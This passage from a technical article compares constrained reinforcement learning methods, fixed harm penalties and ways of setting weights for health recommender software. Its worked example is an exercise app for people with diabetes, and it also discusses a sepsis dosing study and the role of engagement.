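For any fixed $\lambda$, the software faces an ordinary learning problem in which each unit of harm costs $\lambda$ units of reward. At $\lambda=1.5$, the walk is worth $10-1.5=8.5$ minutes and the hard session $16-7.5=8.5$, so they tie. At a slightly lower $\lambda$ the hard session wins, and at a slightly higher one the walk does. The software searches for the right value by adjusting $\lambda$ after each round of experience:

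$$\lambda_{k+1}=\max\big(0,\ \lambda_k+\eta\,(\hat{C}_k-d)\big).$$

Here $\hat{C}_k$ is the harm measured in round $k$ and $\eta$ sets the size of the adjustment. The multiplier rises when measured harm exceeds the limit and falls when it is below the limit. It must not fall below zero, because a negative multiplier would reward the software for causing harm. Designers choose the limit and the software finds the weight, whereas a fixed penalty requires them to choose a weight before they know what harm rate it will produce.

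Suppose the app starts with $\lambda=0$ and uses $\eta=0.2$, measuring reward in minutes a day and harm in events per 1,000 days. It suggests hard sessions for three rounds, while $\lambda$ rises to 0.6, 1.2 and 1.8. It then switches to walks for two rounds, and $\lambda$ falls to 1.4. After that, it repeats a cycle of one round of hard sessions and three rounds of walks. Across each cycle, a quarter of the suggestions are hard sessions and the harm averages exactly 2 events per 1,000 days. However, the app never uses the best policy in any round, because each round causes either 5 events per 1,000 days or 1.

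Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024) explain in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* that this is a general property of the standard method. The theory guarantees good results for a mixture of all the policies tried during learning, but the latest policy may keep oscillating around the optimum. Designers who stop training and release the latest policy could get either of the app's two harm rates, depending on when they stop.

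The main alternative is constrained policy optimisation (CPO), from Achiam and colleagues. At each update, CPO uses data from the current policy to estimate the reward and harm of slightly different policies. It chooses the one with the highest estimated reward among those that appear to meet the limit, and it calculates the multiplier from scratch each time. If the current policy is over the limit and no small change appears to fix that, CPO uses the next update only to reduce harm.

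CPO guarantees that after each update, harm exceeds the limit by at most $\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon/(1-\gamma)^2$, where $\delta$ controls how far one update may move the policy, and $\epsilon$ is the largest change in expected later harm, in any state, from letting the new policy make one decision. This bound is loose, since with $\gamma=0.9$ and $\delta=0.01$ it allows an excess of almost 13 times $\epsilon$. In the paper's tests on simulated robots, CPO stayed much closer to the limit than this, while the multiplier method often overshot or undershot. But *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) cites a later comparison in which simple multiplier methods did as well as CPO or better. Both comparisons used simulated robots, so they are weak evidence about which method would suit patients.

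### A proposal for behavioural health

*Towards Emotionally Intelligent and Responsible Reinforcement Learning* (Keerthana and Gupta, 2025) applies the CMDP to software that supports people with conditions such as depression, serious mental illness or addiction. The state combines facts about the user, their past engagement and an estimate of their emotional condition from text, voice or self-report. The reward favours engagement and suggestions that suit the user's mood. The harm signal counts ethical or emotional violations, and the ceiling $d$ sets how much inappropriate recommendation, distress or clinically unsafe action is tolerated. A multiplier rises when the total measured harm exceeds $d$.

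The paper describes a simulation that researchers could run to compare its method with fixed rules, a learner that optimizes only engagement, and a learner with a simple emotional penalty. Its conclusion refers to experiments in simulated environments, but the paper reports no experiments or results.

The design also needs several corrections before anyone builds it. Keerthana and Gupta describe the constraint as enforcing hard safety limits, but a ceiling on an expected total does not rule out any individual recommendation. Because the total combines very different kinds of harm, the software could offset one dangerous suggestion to a suicidal user by sending fewer tactless messages, depending on how the designers score each violation. Such a suggestion belongs under a hard limit. The design also counts safety violations both as a penalty in the reward and in the harm signal, so the multiplier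 no longer shows the full weight the software gives to harm. Finally, the published update has no floor at zero, so a long period without violations could make the multiplier negative.

The limit also covers only the harm that the software detects. If the emotion classifier misses half of all distress, a policy that keeps detected distress exactly at the limit causes twice the permitted amount.

### Different suggestions for patients in the same state

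The app's best policy chooses at random whether to suggest a hard session or a walk to each patient. Such random choices are typical of a CMDP. *Fast Adaptation of Activity Sensing Policies in Mobile Devices* (2016) gives a general method for one limit, which is to mix the policy that is best at a slightly higher multiplier with the one that is best at a slightly lower multiplier, in the proportion that uses the whole allowance. For the app, the share of walks is $(5-2)/(5-1)=3/4$. The random choice need not affect many patients because, according to *Reinforcement Learning*, an optimal policy randomises in at most as many states as there are limits. An app with a hundred states and one limit would need to randomise in only one of them.

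*A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) warns that choosing a patient's treatment by coin flip may be inappropriate or even unethical. *Constrained Markov decision processes for response-adaptive procedures in clinical trials* (2024) points out that the randomisation a CMDP produces is usually welcome in clinical trials. But doctors randomise patients in a trial because they do not know which treatment is better and want to find out, whereas the app randomises to use up an allowance, even if the resulting data later prove useful.

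A better defence is that, with a multiplier of 1.5 minutes per event, the walk and the hard session are equally good once the app subtracts the penalty for harm, so no patient receives an inferior suggestion. This defence depends on the multiplier suiting each patient, but the multiplier is derived from a limit on the whole population. Someone who lives alone and fears a low at night may think avoiding one event is worth far more than 25 hours of exercise, and the walk is clearly better for that person.

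The tie is therefore a good reason to ask the patient. *Non-Deterministic Policies in Markovian Decision Processes* (2014) proposes software that offers a set of near-optimal options, and a physician chooses among them based on side effects, patient preference or expense. The app could likewise offer both activities and explain the difference in risk, but it would then lose precise control of the average. If 40% of patients chose the hard session, the rate would be 2.6 events per 1,000 days, and the designers would have to decide whether the limit should override informed choices.

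If designers use a lottery, the timing of the draw affects who bears the risk. When the app draws afresh each day, every patient can expect 2 events in 1,000 days. If it draws once per patient and keeps the result, a quarter of patients can expect 5 events and the rest 1. The average is the same, so the two methods are equivalent under the CMDP. Theoretical work often assumes a single draw. For instance, Ni and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Constrained Meta Reinforcement Learning with Provable Test-Time Safety*, define a mixture as choosing one policy at the beginning and following it throughout. A daily draw is fairer, and a fixed rotation with a hard session every fourth day achieves the same average without a lottery.

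Designers can also require one suggestion per state and accept a lower reward. *Linear programming-based solution methods for constrained partially observable Markov decision processes* (2022) notes that this is often preferred in medical applications, and finds that the loss can be substantial in a small navigation problem. In the app, the best fixed suggestion is the walk, which gives 10 minutes instead of 11.5, a loss of 13%.

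Patients usually differ enough to make a lottery unnecessary. The software can rank them by how much benefit the riskier option adds per unit of extra harm, then recommend that option from the top of the ranking down until the harm allowance is used up. *Constrained discounted Markov decision processes with Borel state spaces* (Feinberg, Jaśkiewicz and Nowak, 2018) proves that an optimal policy without randomisation exists under technical conditions, chiefly that no single state has a positive probability.

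Liu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Optimal Dynamic Treatment Regimens Subject to Stagewise Risk Controls*, derived rules of this kind using data from DURABLE, a randomised trial of insulin regimens for type 2 diabetes. They looked for the rule that most reduced HbA1c, a blood measure of average glucose over two to three months, while keeping average hypoglycaemia below a ceiling in each of two 24-week stages. Without ceilings, the best rule started everyone on a twice-daily insulin mixture and reduced HbA1c by an estimated 1.71 percentage points.

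With a moderate ceiling on the first stage alone, the rule started only 50.7% of patients on the twice-daily mixture and the others on once-daily insulin glargine, a less intensive treatment. The estimated reduction in HbA1c was 1.62 points, while the study's measure of first-stage hypoglycaemia fell from 1.04 to 0.92. The recommendation depended on patient characteristics, with the mixture recommended to 62.7% of patients with a starting HbA1c between 7% and 8% but 46.3% of those between 9% and 10%.

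These are estimates from trial records, since nobody treated patients according to the rule. The method also assumes that hypoglycaemia in each stage depends only on the current treatment. That is plausible for 24-week stages but not for an app that decides every day, because hypoglycaemia can occur more than 24 hours after exercise.

### Averages that hide the patients most at risk

An average of 2 events per patient can mean that every patient suffers 2, or that 90% suffer 1 and 10% suffer 11, since $0.9\times1+0.1\times11=2$. The smaller group might be people who no longer feel the warning signs of low blood sugar. With a limit of 2, the multiplier does not change in either case, because measured harm equals the limit.

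The scale used to measure harm can further hide these patients. Liu and colleagues took the logarithm of each patient's number of episodes because a few patients had extremely large counts. This is a reasonable way to stabilise a statistical estimate, but it means that a patient's twentieth episode adds much less to the measured harm than the second. The ceiling therefore gives the weakest protection to patients with the most episodes.

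One remedy is a separate limit, with its own multiplier, for each group of patients. If the app applied the limit of 2 events to both groups, it would have to make much safer suggestions to the 10%. It could also give the other 90% more hard sessions, until their rate rose from 1 event to 2. The overall average might therefore stay the same while the harm was distributed more fairly. Designers who also want total harm to fall need to keep the overall limit and lower it.

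Group limits require data that identify the groups, so they cannot protect a group that the data don't record. They also require enough events in each group. At the permitted rate, a group accumulates 20 events in about 10,000 patient-days. If the group makes up a tenth of users, the app needs 100,000 patient-days in total, for example 1,000 patients for 100 days.

Setting a limit for each patient avoids defining groups, but individual histories contain very little information about rare events. If events occur independently, a patient with a rate of 2 per 1,000 days has an 82% chance of none in the first 100 days, and a patient with a rate of 11 per 1,000 days still has a 33% chance. The software therefore has to use data from similar patients or a more frequent signal, such as the time glucose spends just above the danger level.

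Ni and Kamgarpour's method trains on many simulated tasks, which in health care would be patients, and learns a set of good policies plus one that is safe across all the tasks. With a new patient, it would start from the safe policy and adapt gradually, keeping that patient's expected harm within the limit with high probability. The method requires a single policy that is safe for everyone, with some margin. Rest might serve as that policy in the exercise app, but no single insulin dose is safe for every patient with diabetes. Ni and Kamgarpour tested the method only in a gridworld, a simple simulated environment of squares.

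Researchers have also tried giving each state its own multiplier, so that safety in one state cannot offset harm in another. A neural network estimates these multipliers because there are too many states to handle one by one. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that the network can wrongly penalise safe states that resemble dangerous ones. The exercise app might then discourage walking at an adequate glucose level. The paper describes stable training under such limits as a previously open problem and proposes a more stable method.

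A limit on the worst cases requires no group labels. For example, designers might cap the average number of events among the worst-affected 10% of patients, which statisticians call the conditional value at risk. In the unequal population, this average is 11. Achiam and colleagues cite earlier work by Chow and colleagues on learning a policy and its multipliers under similar risk limits.

The cap has to allow for chance variation between patients. Even if every patient had the same underlying rate of 2 events per 1,000 days, the 10% with the most events would average nearly 5 over that period. A cap of 4 would therefore rule out a policy that exposes every patient to the same risk. Designers need long records of individual patients to set and check the cap, because a list of events without patient identities cannot show whether 11 events happened to one patient or to 11.

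Some harm is invisible even in complete records. Wu, Jiang and Luo (2025), in *Safe Individualized Treatment Rules with Controllable Harm Rates*, count a patient as harmed if treatment leaves that person worse off than no treatment would have. In their example, a drug that helps 80% of a group and harms 20% has the same average benefit as one that helps 60% and harms nobody. Their method caps the proportion of patients harmed by giving treatment only when the chance of benefit exceeds $1+\beta$ times the chance of harm, where $\beta$ rises as the cap tightens.

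The rate of harm is hard to estimate because nobody observes the same patient both with and without treatment. Suppose half the patients in each arm of a trial recover. The treatment may have affected nobody, or it may have cured half the patients and prevented the recovery of the other half. A larger trial would estimate the recovery rates more precisely but would not resolve this ambiguity. Wu and colleagues therefore offer a cautious version of the limit, which assumes the worst harm rate consistent with the data, and a less restrictive one, which relies on experts to judge how closely a patient's two possible outcomes are related.

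### Breaking the limit while learning

The app in the worked example caused 5 events per 1,000 days in each of its first three rounds. If each round covered 10,000 patient-days, patients suffered 150 events in those three rounds, when the limit allowed 60. The later rounds of walks brought the running average back towards 2, but they did not undo the harm.

Much of the theory nevertheless lets safe rounds offset harmful ones. Over the app's four-round cycle, harm is 3 events above the limit once and 1 event below it three times, so the differences sum to zero. Müller, Ramponi and colleagues (2023), in *Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, reject this accounting and do not consider such behaviour safe in practice. If designers add up only the amounts above the limit, the app's total grows by 3 every cycle. The 2024 paper on no-regret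 learning offers a method that damps the oscillations, so this total grows more slowly than the number of rounds. Most rounds then come close to meeting the limit, although early ones may still exceed it badly.

Engineers have also tried to make the multiplier respond faster. Stooke and colleagues explain that the standard update adds up past excesses, so it responds late and then keeps penalising after harm has fallen. They add two terms, one based on the current excess and the other on how quickly harm is rising. This greatly reduced violations in simulated robot tasks. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) reports further improvement with a more elaborate controller, again only in simulation. A faster response still depends on prompt measurement, and a health app may take weeks to record enough events to show that harm has exceeded the limit.

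A simpler precaution is to start with a high multiplier. If the app began at 3 instead of 0, it would suggest walks for eight rounds before trying a hard session, and would lose only 1.5 minutes a day compared with the best policy. Achiam and colleagues found that a very high starting value kept their simulated robots within the limit but could greatly reduce reward. They also warn that the protection wears off. Once the multiplier has fallen, the software may find a new, more harmful way to earn reward, and harm can then rise faster than the multiplier.

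The strongest guarantees require a policy that designers already know to be safe. In *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs*, Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) have the software use that policy until it has collected enough data about the policy. The software then considers other policies, but only those whose harm stays within the limit even on a pessimistic estimate. It uses optimistic estimates of reward, so it still explores. Under the paper's assumptions, every policy it uses meets the limit with high probability. *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (2021) also starts with a known safe policy and tries others once the estimates are good enough.

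The wait depends on the safety margin, which is how far the known policy's harm lies below the limit. In Kitamura and colleagues' analysis, halving the margin quadruples the maximum number of rounds the software may have to spend on that policy. The exercise app could start with rest, which has a margin of 2 events but adds no activity, or with walks, which add 10 minutes of activity but have a margin of only 1 event.

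For many treatments, the natural starting policy is existing care, but its harm rate may already exceed the limit, or hospitals may not have measured it well enough to know. The guarantee also covers only each policy's expected harm, so individual patients can still be injured even when every policy in use meets the limit.

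## Harm as a penalty in the reward, and how its weight is chosen

The simplest alternative to a ceiling on average harm is a penalty with a fixed weight $w$. The reward $R_t$ becomes $R_t-w\,C_t$, and training looks for the policy with the highest

$$J_w(\pi)=J_R(\pi)-w\,J_C(\pi).$$

The multiplier method adjusts this weight during training, whereas here the designers fix it in advance.

In the exercise app, a weight of 1 means that the designers would give up one active minute a day to avoid one low-sugar event per 1,000 days. The code would therefore subtract 1,000 minutes from the reward whenever an event occurred. The table shows each suggestion's score, in minutes a day, at several weights.

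| Penalty weight | Rest | Gentle walk | Hard session | The app suggests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 16 | Hard session |
| 1.4 | 0 | 8.6 | 9 | Hard session |
| 1.6 | 0 | 8.4 | 8 | Walk |
| 9 | 0 | 1 | −29 | Walk |
| 11 | 0 | −1 | −39 | Rest |

In the table, any weight below 1.5 gives 5 events per 1,000 days, and any weight between 1.5 and 10 gives 1. At exactly 1.5, the walk and the hard session tie, so the rate of harm depends on how the code breaks ties. No fixed weight reliably produces the limit of 2 events. A designer who raised the weight from 0 to 1.4 would see no effect and might conclude that the penalty did not work, although raising it slightly further, past 1.5, would change every suggestion.

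### When a weight and a limit agree

A penalty and a limit lead to the same policy if the best policy at weight $w$ causes exactly the permitted harm $d$. To see why, call that policy $\pi^*$ and compare it with any other policy $\pi$ that meets the limit. Because $\pi^*$ has the highest penalised value,

$$J_R(\pi)\le J_R(\pi^*)-w\,\big(d-J_C(\pi)\big)\le J_R(\pi^*),$$

so no policy within the limit earns more reward. The app has no such weight because all its patients are alike, and they all switch from one suggestion to the other at the same point.

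When patients differ, the event rate changes gradually with the weight instead of jumping. Suppose a hard session still adds 6 minutes more than a walk, but the extra events it causes range evenly from 0 to 8 per 1,000 days across patients, with the same average of 4. If the software can tell these patients apart, it suggests the hard session to everyone with fewer than $6/w$ extra events. At a weight of $w = 1.5$, that is the half of patients below 4. They average 2 extra events, which raises the population's rate by 1, to exactly 2. A weight of 1.4 would give 2.15 events and a weight of 1.6 would give 1.88, so small errors in the weight have small effects.

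The weight and the limit lead to the same choices only while the risks stay the same. If every risk doubled, perhaps because patients changed to a different insulin, walks alone would cause 2 events. A fixed weight of 1.5 would still send a quarter of patients to hard sessions, giving 2.5 events and 11.5 minutes. A limit of 2 would allow only walks, giving 10 minutes. The penalty fixes how much each event counts against the reward and lets the number of events change, while the limit does the reverse. Governments face the same choice between taxing pollution and capping it. Designers who have promised a maximum rate of harm need the limit. A fixed weight suits minor harms, such as an unwelcome message, when designers have a better idea of how bad each one is than of how many to allow.

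### Should every harm have a price?

The argument for penalties starts from the premise that a recommender cannot be useful without some risk of harm. Allowing some trade-offs between benefit and harm while refusing others implies an exchange rate between the two. For example, allowing walks but not hard sessions implies a rate of 25 to 167 hours of exercise per harmful event.

Supporters of penalties also argue that unstated exchange rates go uncriticized and tend to be inconsistent. Suppose an app gives up 10 minutes of exercise a day to avoid each event among older users, but only 1.5 minutes among younger ones. Relaxing the rule for older users and tightening it for younger ones would produce more exercise with the same number of events, though older users would suffer more of them. Supporters conclude that designers should state the exchange rate in the reward, where clinicians and patients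 can challenge it.

Opponents of penalties accept that many harms can be weighed against benefits, but they consider some recommendations wrong whatever the benefit, such as a hard exercise session for a patient whose glucose is already dangerously low. A penalty cannot rule out such recommendations, because the software multiplies it by the probability of the harm. If a harmful event has a penalty of 1,000 and a 1-in-2,000 chance of happening, the expected penalty is 0.5, so a benefit of 0.6 outweighs it. The software would make the recommendation every time, and over 2,000 such decisions it would produce 1,200 units of benefit and one harmful event on average.

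Supporters can reply that the weight was too low, since any penalty above 1,200 would have prevented the trade. They can add that if no finite penalty is high enough, the software must avoid every recommendation with any chance of the event, including walks. They can also point out that setting a hard limit requires weighing harm against benefit too. A clinician who bars hard exercise below 100 mg/dL instead of 90 has decided that the events avoided between those readings are worth the lost sessions.

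Raising the weight does not satisfy opponents of the penalty, because a penalty of 2,000 on a 1-in-4,000 chance still lowers the expected reward by only 0.5. They can concede that a cut-off also implies a weight on harm and still object to how a penalty applies it. People choose a cut-off in advance, for a state they can recognise, whereas a penalty relies on the software's estimate of the risk in each case. That estimate is least reliable for rare events. If the true risk is 1 in 2,000 per session, 2,000 sessions have a 37% chance of containing no events, and software that learned only from those sessions could treat the risk as zero.

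Very large penalties also slow learning. With a penalty of 1,000 and a 1-in-2,000 risk of harm, the expected penalty is 0.5, which is 0.1 less than the benefit of 0.6. The software would need about 50,000 trials to bring the standard error of its estimate of the expected penalty down to 0.1, the size of that difference. Discounting further weakens the penalty when harm is delayed.

The opponents have the stronger case wherever experts can recognise the dangerous state. Their argument that estimates are unreliable is enough to justify a hard limit, even if no harm is infinitely bad. For the risk that remains in states that look safe, the supporters are right that a stated weight is better than a hidden one. The exercise app could therefore bar hard sessions below a glucose cut-off and penalise the events that still occur above it. Its designers should also work out the weight on harm that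 the cut-off implies.

### A penalty on sudden dose changes

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, an early medical example, Jia, Burden and colleagues (2020) adapted an earlier recommender for fluids and vasopressors and trained it on US hospital records. They then checked its recommendations for sudden changes in vasopressor dose, a hazard that its reward ignored. Clinicians change these doses gradually because the body clears drugs such as norepinephrine within minutes. A sudden reduction can cause acute low blood pressure, and a sudden increase can cause high blood pressure or an abnormal heart rhythm.

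The recommender had five vasopressor dose levels, from none to a top level with a median of 0.786 micrograms per kilogram per minute. Jia and colleagues found that the learned policy recommended at least one direct jump between none and the top level for 35% of 2,160 test patients, while clinicians had made such a jump for 2.6%.

The researchers made two changes. They added the latest change in dose to the state, and they added a penalty to the training loss, which is the measure of error that training tries to reduce:

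$$\lambda_2\,\max\big(|\Delta|-0.75,\ 0\big),$$

where $\Delta$ is the recommended dose minus the previous dose and $\lambda_2$ is the penalty weight.

| Policy | Patients with a jump | Time on vasopressors | Estimated value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 2.6% | 15% | 7.16 |
| Original recommender | 35% | 38% | 10.9 |
| With both changes | 7.9% | 24% | 8.07 |

The researchers did not test the penalty separately from the new information about the previous dose, so these results do not show how much the penalty itself achieved. The new information could account for much of the improvement. The penalty formula also depends on the dose that the network currently ranks highest, which a small adjustment to the network usually leaves unchanged, so the formula as printed gives training no direction in which to improve. The code may handle this differently.

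The threshold also covers a very narrow range of changes. Going from the lowest non-zero dose, with a median of 0.04, to the top one is a change of 0.746, which is just small enough to be neither penalized nor counted. A policy could therefore avoid the penalty by giving a tiny dose first, then making almost the same jump. Jia and colleagues report that the new recommendations were much smoother overall, but the percentages in the table would look just as good if the policy had done this.

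The estimated values imply that avoiding jumps would lead to surprisingly many deaths. The reward was 15 points if the patient was alive after 90 days and −15 if not, plus smaller amounts for changes in organ function and blood lactate. If the whole loss of 2.83 points came from survival, and discounting made no difference, the safer policy would spare 27 patients in 100 a jump but lead to about 9 more deaths. Preferring it on those terms would mean treating a jump as about a third as bad as a death. It is more plausible that the evaluation overestimated the original policy, because the researchers calculated the values from a model fitted to hospital records that contained few of the jumps this policy recommended.

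Jia, Lawton and colleagues (2021) explain in *Safety-Driven Design of Machine Learning for Sepsis Treatment* how they chose the hazard, a sudden change in vasopressor dose. Two safety engineers, an intensive care consultant and two machine-learning engineers reviewed each step of the treatment workflow, asking what would happen if an action were missing, unnecessary, late or incorrect. They identified six hazards in giving vasopressors and listed 19 possible causes of a sudden dose change, ranging from a kinked line to a doctor accepting the software's advice too readily.

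This analysis gave a reason to penalise sudden changes but not a value for the weight, which the paper treats as a tuning parameter. The team had required the rate of sudden changes to be "close to clinician practice", and judged that the new policy met this requirement with 8% of patients affected, compared with 3% under clinicians. A hard limit on moves between no dose and the top dose, in either direction, would have reduced the figure to zero. But clinicians had made such jumps themselves, perhaps for good reasons in an emergency. If so, a penalty, or a hard limit that a doctor can override, would suit this hazard better than an absolute ban.

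### Where weights come from

The simplest way to choose the weight is by clinical judgement. Few doctors could say how many minutes of exercise a low-sugar event is worth, but they can compare the walk with the hard session once they see the activity and events each produces. If they prefer the walk, the weight is above 1.5, and further comparisons can narrow the range. Doctors will disagree, and they do not bear the consequences, so Zhao wants developers to record who chose the objective and whose outcomes it counts. Some developers now use language models to turn a programme's goals into a reward. Zhao asks them to record how each stakeholder's statement links to a term in the reward and to the behaviour it produces.

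Patients can supply weights through a discrete-choice experiment, a survey that asks people to choose between hypothetical treatments. Researchers fit a model in which each feature of a treatment adds to its appeal or reduces it:

$$U=\beta_g\,G-\beta_h\,H,\qquad P(\text{A over B})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(U_A-U_B)}}.$$

In a survey about diabetes drugs, $G$ might be the reduction in HbA1c in percentage points and $H$ the number of low-blood-sugar events a year. With invented estimates of $\beta_g=1.2$ and $\beta_h=0.3$, a drug A that lowers HbA1c by 1 point more than drug B but causes 2 more events a year has an advantage of $1.2-0.6=0.6$, and the model predicts that 65% of people would choose it. The penalty weight is the ratio $0.3/1.2=0.25$, so avoiding one event a year is worth a 0.25-point reduction in HbA1c.

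That ratio does not show that 35% of people would choose the other drug. Using it also assumes that every event is equally bad and that people can judge events they may never have experienced. Its units must also match the recommender's. In the DURABLE analysis described earlier, a ceiling on hypoglycaemia reduced the improvement in HbA1c by 0.09 points and the hypoglycaemia measure by 0.12, so 0.75 points of improvement were lost per unit of hypoglycaemia avoided. But that unit is a step on a logarithmic scale, so the 0.75 cannot be compared directly with the survey's 0.25 per event. The exercise app measures benefit in minutes, so its designers would first need to know how much an active minute lowers HbA1c.

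Quality-of-life measures put different benefits and harms on one scale. Health economists rate a state of health from 0 (equivalent to death) to 1 (full health), then multiply by the time spent in it. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that one extra active minute a day raises quality of life by 0.0005. Over 1,000 days, this adds up to half a day of full health. If an event lowers quality of life by 0.2 for one day, the loss is 0.2 days, so the weight is $0.2/0.5=0.4$ and the app suggests only hard sessions. If fear of another event keeps quality of life equally low for ten days, the loss is 2 days, so the weight is 4 and the app suggests only walks. The weight therefore depends on how long the fear lasts, which a glucose sensor cannot measure.

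Developers can also tune the weight in a simulator, raising it until the simulated harm falls to an acceptable level. The acceptable level then does the work of a limit, and the weight is only as good as the simulator. *A digital twin-based comparative reinforcement learning framework for personalized behavioral recommendation*, by Chatterjee and Avazov (2026), shows how much can depend on the simulated patients. Its digital twins are synthetic users with habits, surroundings and a tendency to ignore advice or drop out. Each day the recommender makes one of eight suggestions, such as a 30-minute walk or an early night. Its score is

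$$r_t^{\text{eff}}=r_t-\sum_j \lambda_j\,\mathbf{1}[\text{target } j \text{ missed}],$$

where $r_t$ rewards healthy behaviour and low stress, and each $\lambda_j$ is the penalty for missing one target based on World Health Organization guidance or for exceeding an environmental threshold.

Most of these penalties are extra goals, because the app has not necessarily harmed a user who sleeps badly or eats too few vegetables. A penalty for suggesting outdoor activity in polluted air is closer to a guardrail. The design also counts many targets twice, since users earn reward for meeting them and lose points for missing them. Because each target is all or nothing, 29 minutes of activity incurs the same penalty as none.

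Chatterjee and Avazov compared five learning methods over a simulated year. With 200 users, average scores ranged only from −15.65 to −15.13, and in pairwise tests the most complex method was not significantly better than any other. In a separate test, that method's score rose from −11.2 to 8.6 when they removed the assumption that healthy habits decay over time. That assumption therefore affected the score far more than the choice of algorithm did, and it could just as easily distort a weight tuned in the simulator. The article doesn't give the values of its weights, although the code is public. It also combines reward and penalties in one reported score, so readers cannot tell whether a better result came from more healthy behaviour or fewer missed targets.

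### Choosing without a single weight

Designers can postpone the choice of weight until they have seen what each option would achieve. They first discard any policy if another is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. The remaining policies form the Pareto frontier. In the exercise app, they would discard the mixture of hard sessions and rest, because mixing hard sessions with walks adds more activity for the same 2 events. Clinicians and patients then choose from the frontier by comparing the minutes and events each policy would produce. In the sepsis study, the clinicians' policy, the original recommender and the modified one would all stay on the frontier, because each policy with fewer jumps also had a lower estimated value.

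Li (2026) applied this approach in *Balancing Stakeholder Needs in Adolescent mHealth Personalization Using Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology. The recommender suggests daily challenges that teach young people to cope with difficult events. Users want challenges that are enjoyable, useful and not too long, while clinicians want users to complete challenges and practise a variety of coping strategies. Li used data from 317 people aged 16 to 25 who had tried the challenges in an earlier study. The software computed policies using different weights on five goals, and discarded any policy if another did at least as well on every goal and better on at least one. Li then compared several ways of choosing suggestions in 1,000 simulated users over 28 days.

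| How the app chooses | Enjoyment | Usefulness | Variety | Challenges completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usefulness only | +28% | +30% | −21% | +18% |
| Variety only | −13% | −19% | +19% | −6% |
| Equal weights | +20% | +14% | +23% | +13% |
| Weights based on links with completion | +30% | +28% | −15% | +20% |
| Clinicians' goals first | +18% | +10% | +22% | +13% |
| User picks from up to three suggestions | +29% | +25% | +12% | +21% |

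Compared with random suggestions, equal weights increased variety by 23%, while weights based on each goal's correlation with completing challenges reduced it by 15%, although both choices sound reasonable. Optimising for variety alone produced slightly less variety than equal weights. The reward counted suggestions from neglected categories, whereas the evaluation counted completed challenges, and users completed fewer of them.

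Letting users choose improved all the outcomes in the simulation, but Li had raised this option's completion probability by about 0.031, based on the earlier study's finding that people completed more challenges when they could change the suggestion. That adjustment accounts for roughly a fifth of the increase in completion. It also raises the enjoyment and usefulness scores, which count an uncompleted challenge as zero. All the policies had a further advantage over random suggestions because Li built the simulator from the same data used to train them. The thesis is useful evidence that the goals conflict, but weaker evidence that real users would benefit as much. The goals it studies are competing benefits, and an app that offers users a choice still needs hard limits to keep dangerous options off the list.

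Building the frontier from weighted sums can miss good policies. Suppose the exercise app could also suggest a brisk walk, which adds 11 minutes and causes 2 events. If the app must give everyone the same suggestion every day, the brisk walk is the best choice within the limit of 2 events, but no penalty weight gives it the highest score. At a weight of 1.5 it scores 8, while the gentle walk and the hard session both score 8.5. At any other weight, at least one of those two still scores higher than the brisk walk. Li's method also relies on weighted sums, so it could miss such policies too. Designers can find them by setting a limit on harm and solving the problem at several values of that limit.

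Another approach is to rank the objectives. The software first finds the policies that do best on the most important objective, then uses the next objective to choose among them. Under a strict ranking, the app always suggests rest if avoiding low blood sugar comes first, or the hard session if activity does. Designers therefore usually allow some slack, for example by accepting any policy within 1 event of the minimum. This lets the app suggest walks, but the slack is then a limit on harm, and someone still has to choose its size. Ranking works better between two harms of very different severity. An app could first minimise events that need emergency treatment, then use mild events only to choose between policies that tie on the severe ones.

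Sensitivity analysis keeps the single weight but shows how much the suggestion depends on it. Zhao argues that a credible result should include the region in which a policy remains acceptable. For the walk, that region runs from 1.5 to 10. Clinicians whose preferred weights range from 3 to 8 therefore don't need to agree on one, because all of those weights support the same suggestion. If their weights range from 1 to 3, the disagreement can change the suggestion, and the designers should take it back to clinicians and patients.

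The estimated risks need the same treatment. If the hard session causes 4 events per 1,000 days instead of 5, the weight at which the app switches to walks rises from 1.5 to 2. With a weight of 1.8 from a patient survey, the app would recommend the hard session at the lower risk and the walk at the higher one. Better data on how often hard sessions cause low blood sugar might settle the choice, but repeating the survey would not.

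## Engagement and burden as objective, proxy or guardrail

The penalties and limits described so far mostly concern events that everyone counts as harm, such as low blood sugar. Engagement and burden are harder to classify. Opening an app can help a patient recover, but it can also be a symptom of the illness. A prompt can be part of the treatment and still lead the patient to delete the app. Designers therefore have to decide whether each measure is an objective, a proxy or a guardrail before they choose its weight.

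### Three roles for engagement

Engagement is the objective when the recommender is rewarded for app use and the designers would want more use whether or not it improved health. A company that sells subscriptions has a commercial reason to choose this reward. The medical case for it is weak unless using the app is itself the treatment, as with an app-guided breathing exercise. Even then, the number of exercises completed is a better measure than how often the patient opens the app.

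Engagement is a proxy when designers reward it because they believe it improves a health outcome that they cannot measure quickly. For example, a notification from an app about dietary salt might work by getting people to open the app and look up a meal. It might also remind them to choose a different dish without opening anything. The total reduction in salt per notification is then

$$\text{reduction}=a\,b+c,$$

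where $a$ is the number of extra openings the notification causes, $b$ is the salt avoided per extra opening, and $c$ is the salt avoided by other routes. A recommender that earns reward for openings learns only about $a$. With invented numbers, let each extra opening save 100 mg of sodium. A notification that names a salty dish causes 0.2 extra openings and saves another 100 mg directly, for a total of 120 mg. A notification about a new badge causes 0.5 extra openings and saves nothing else, for a total of 50 mg. The recommender prefers the badge.

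Engagement can also be a floor. The recommender then pursues a health reward, and the guardrail requires that enough patients keep using the app:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\text{health reward}]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \Pr_{\pi}(\text{patient still active at week 12})\ge\rho .$$

The engagement floor is there because an app cannot help someone who has deleted it. The floor should count active patients rather than app openings, because a few heavy users can keep the average number of openings high after most patients have left.

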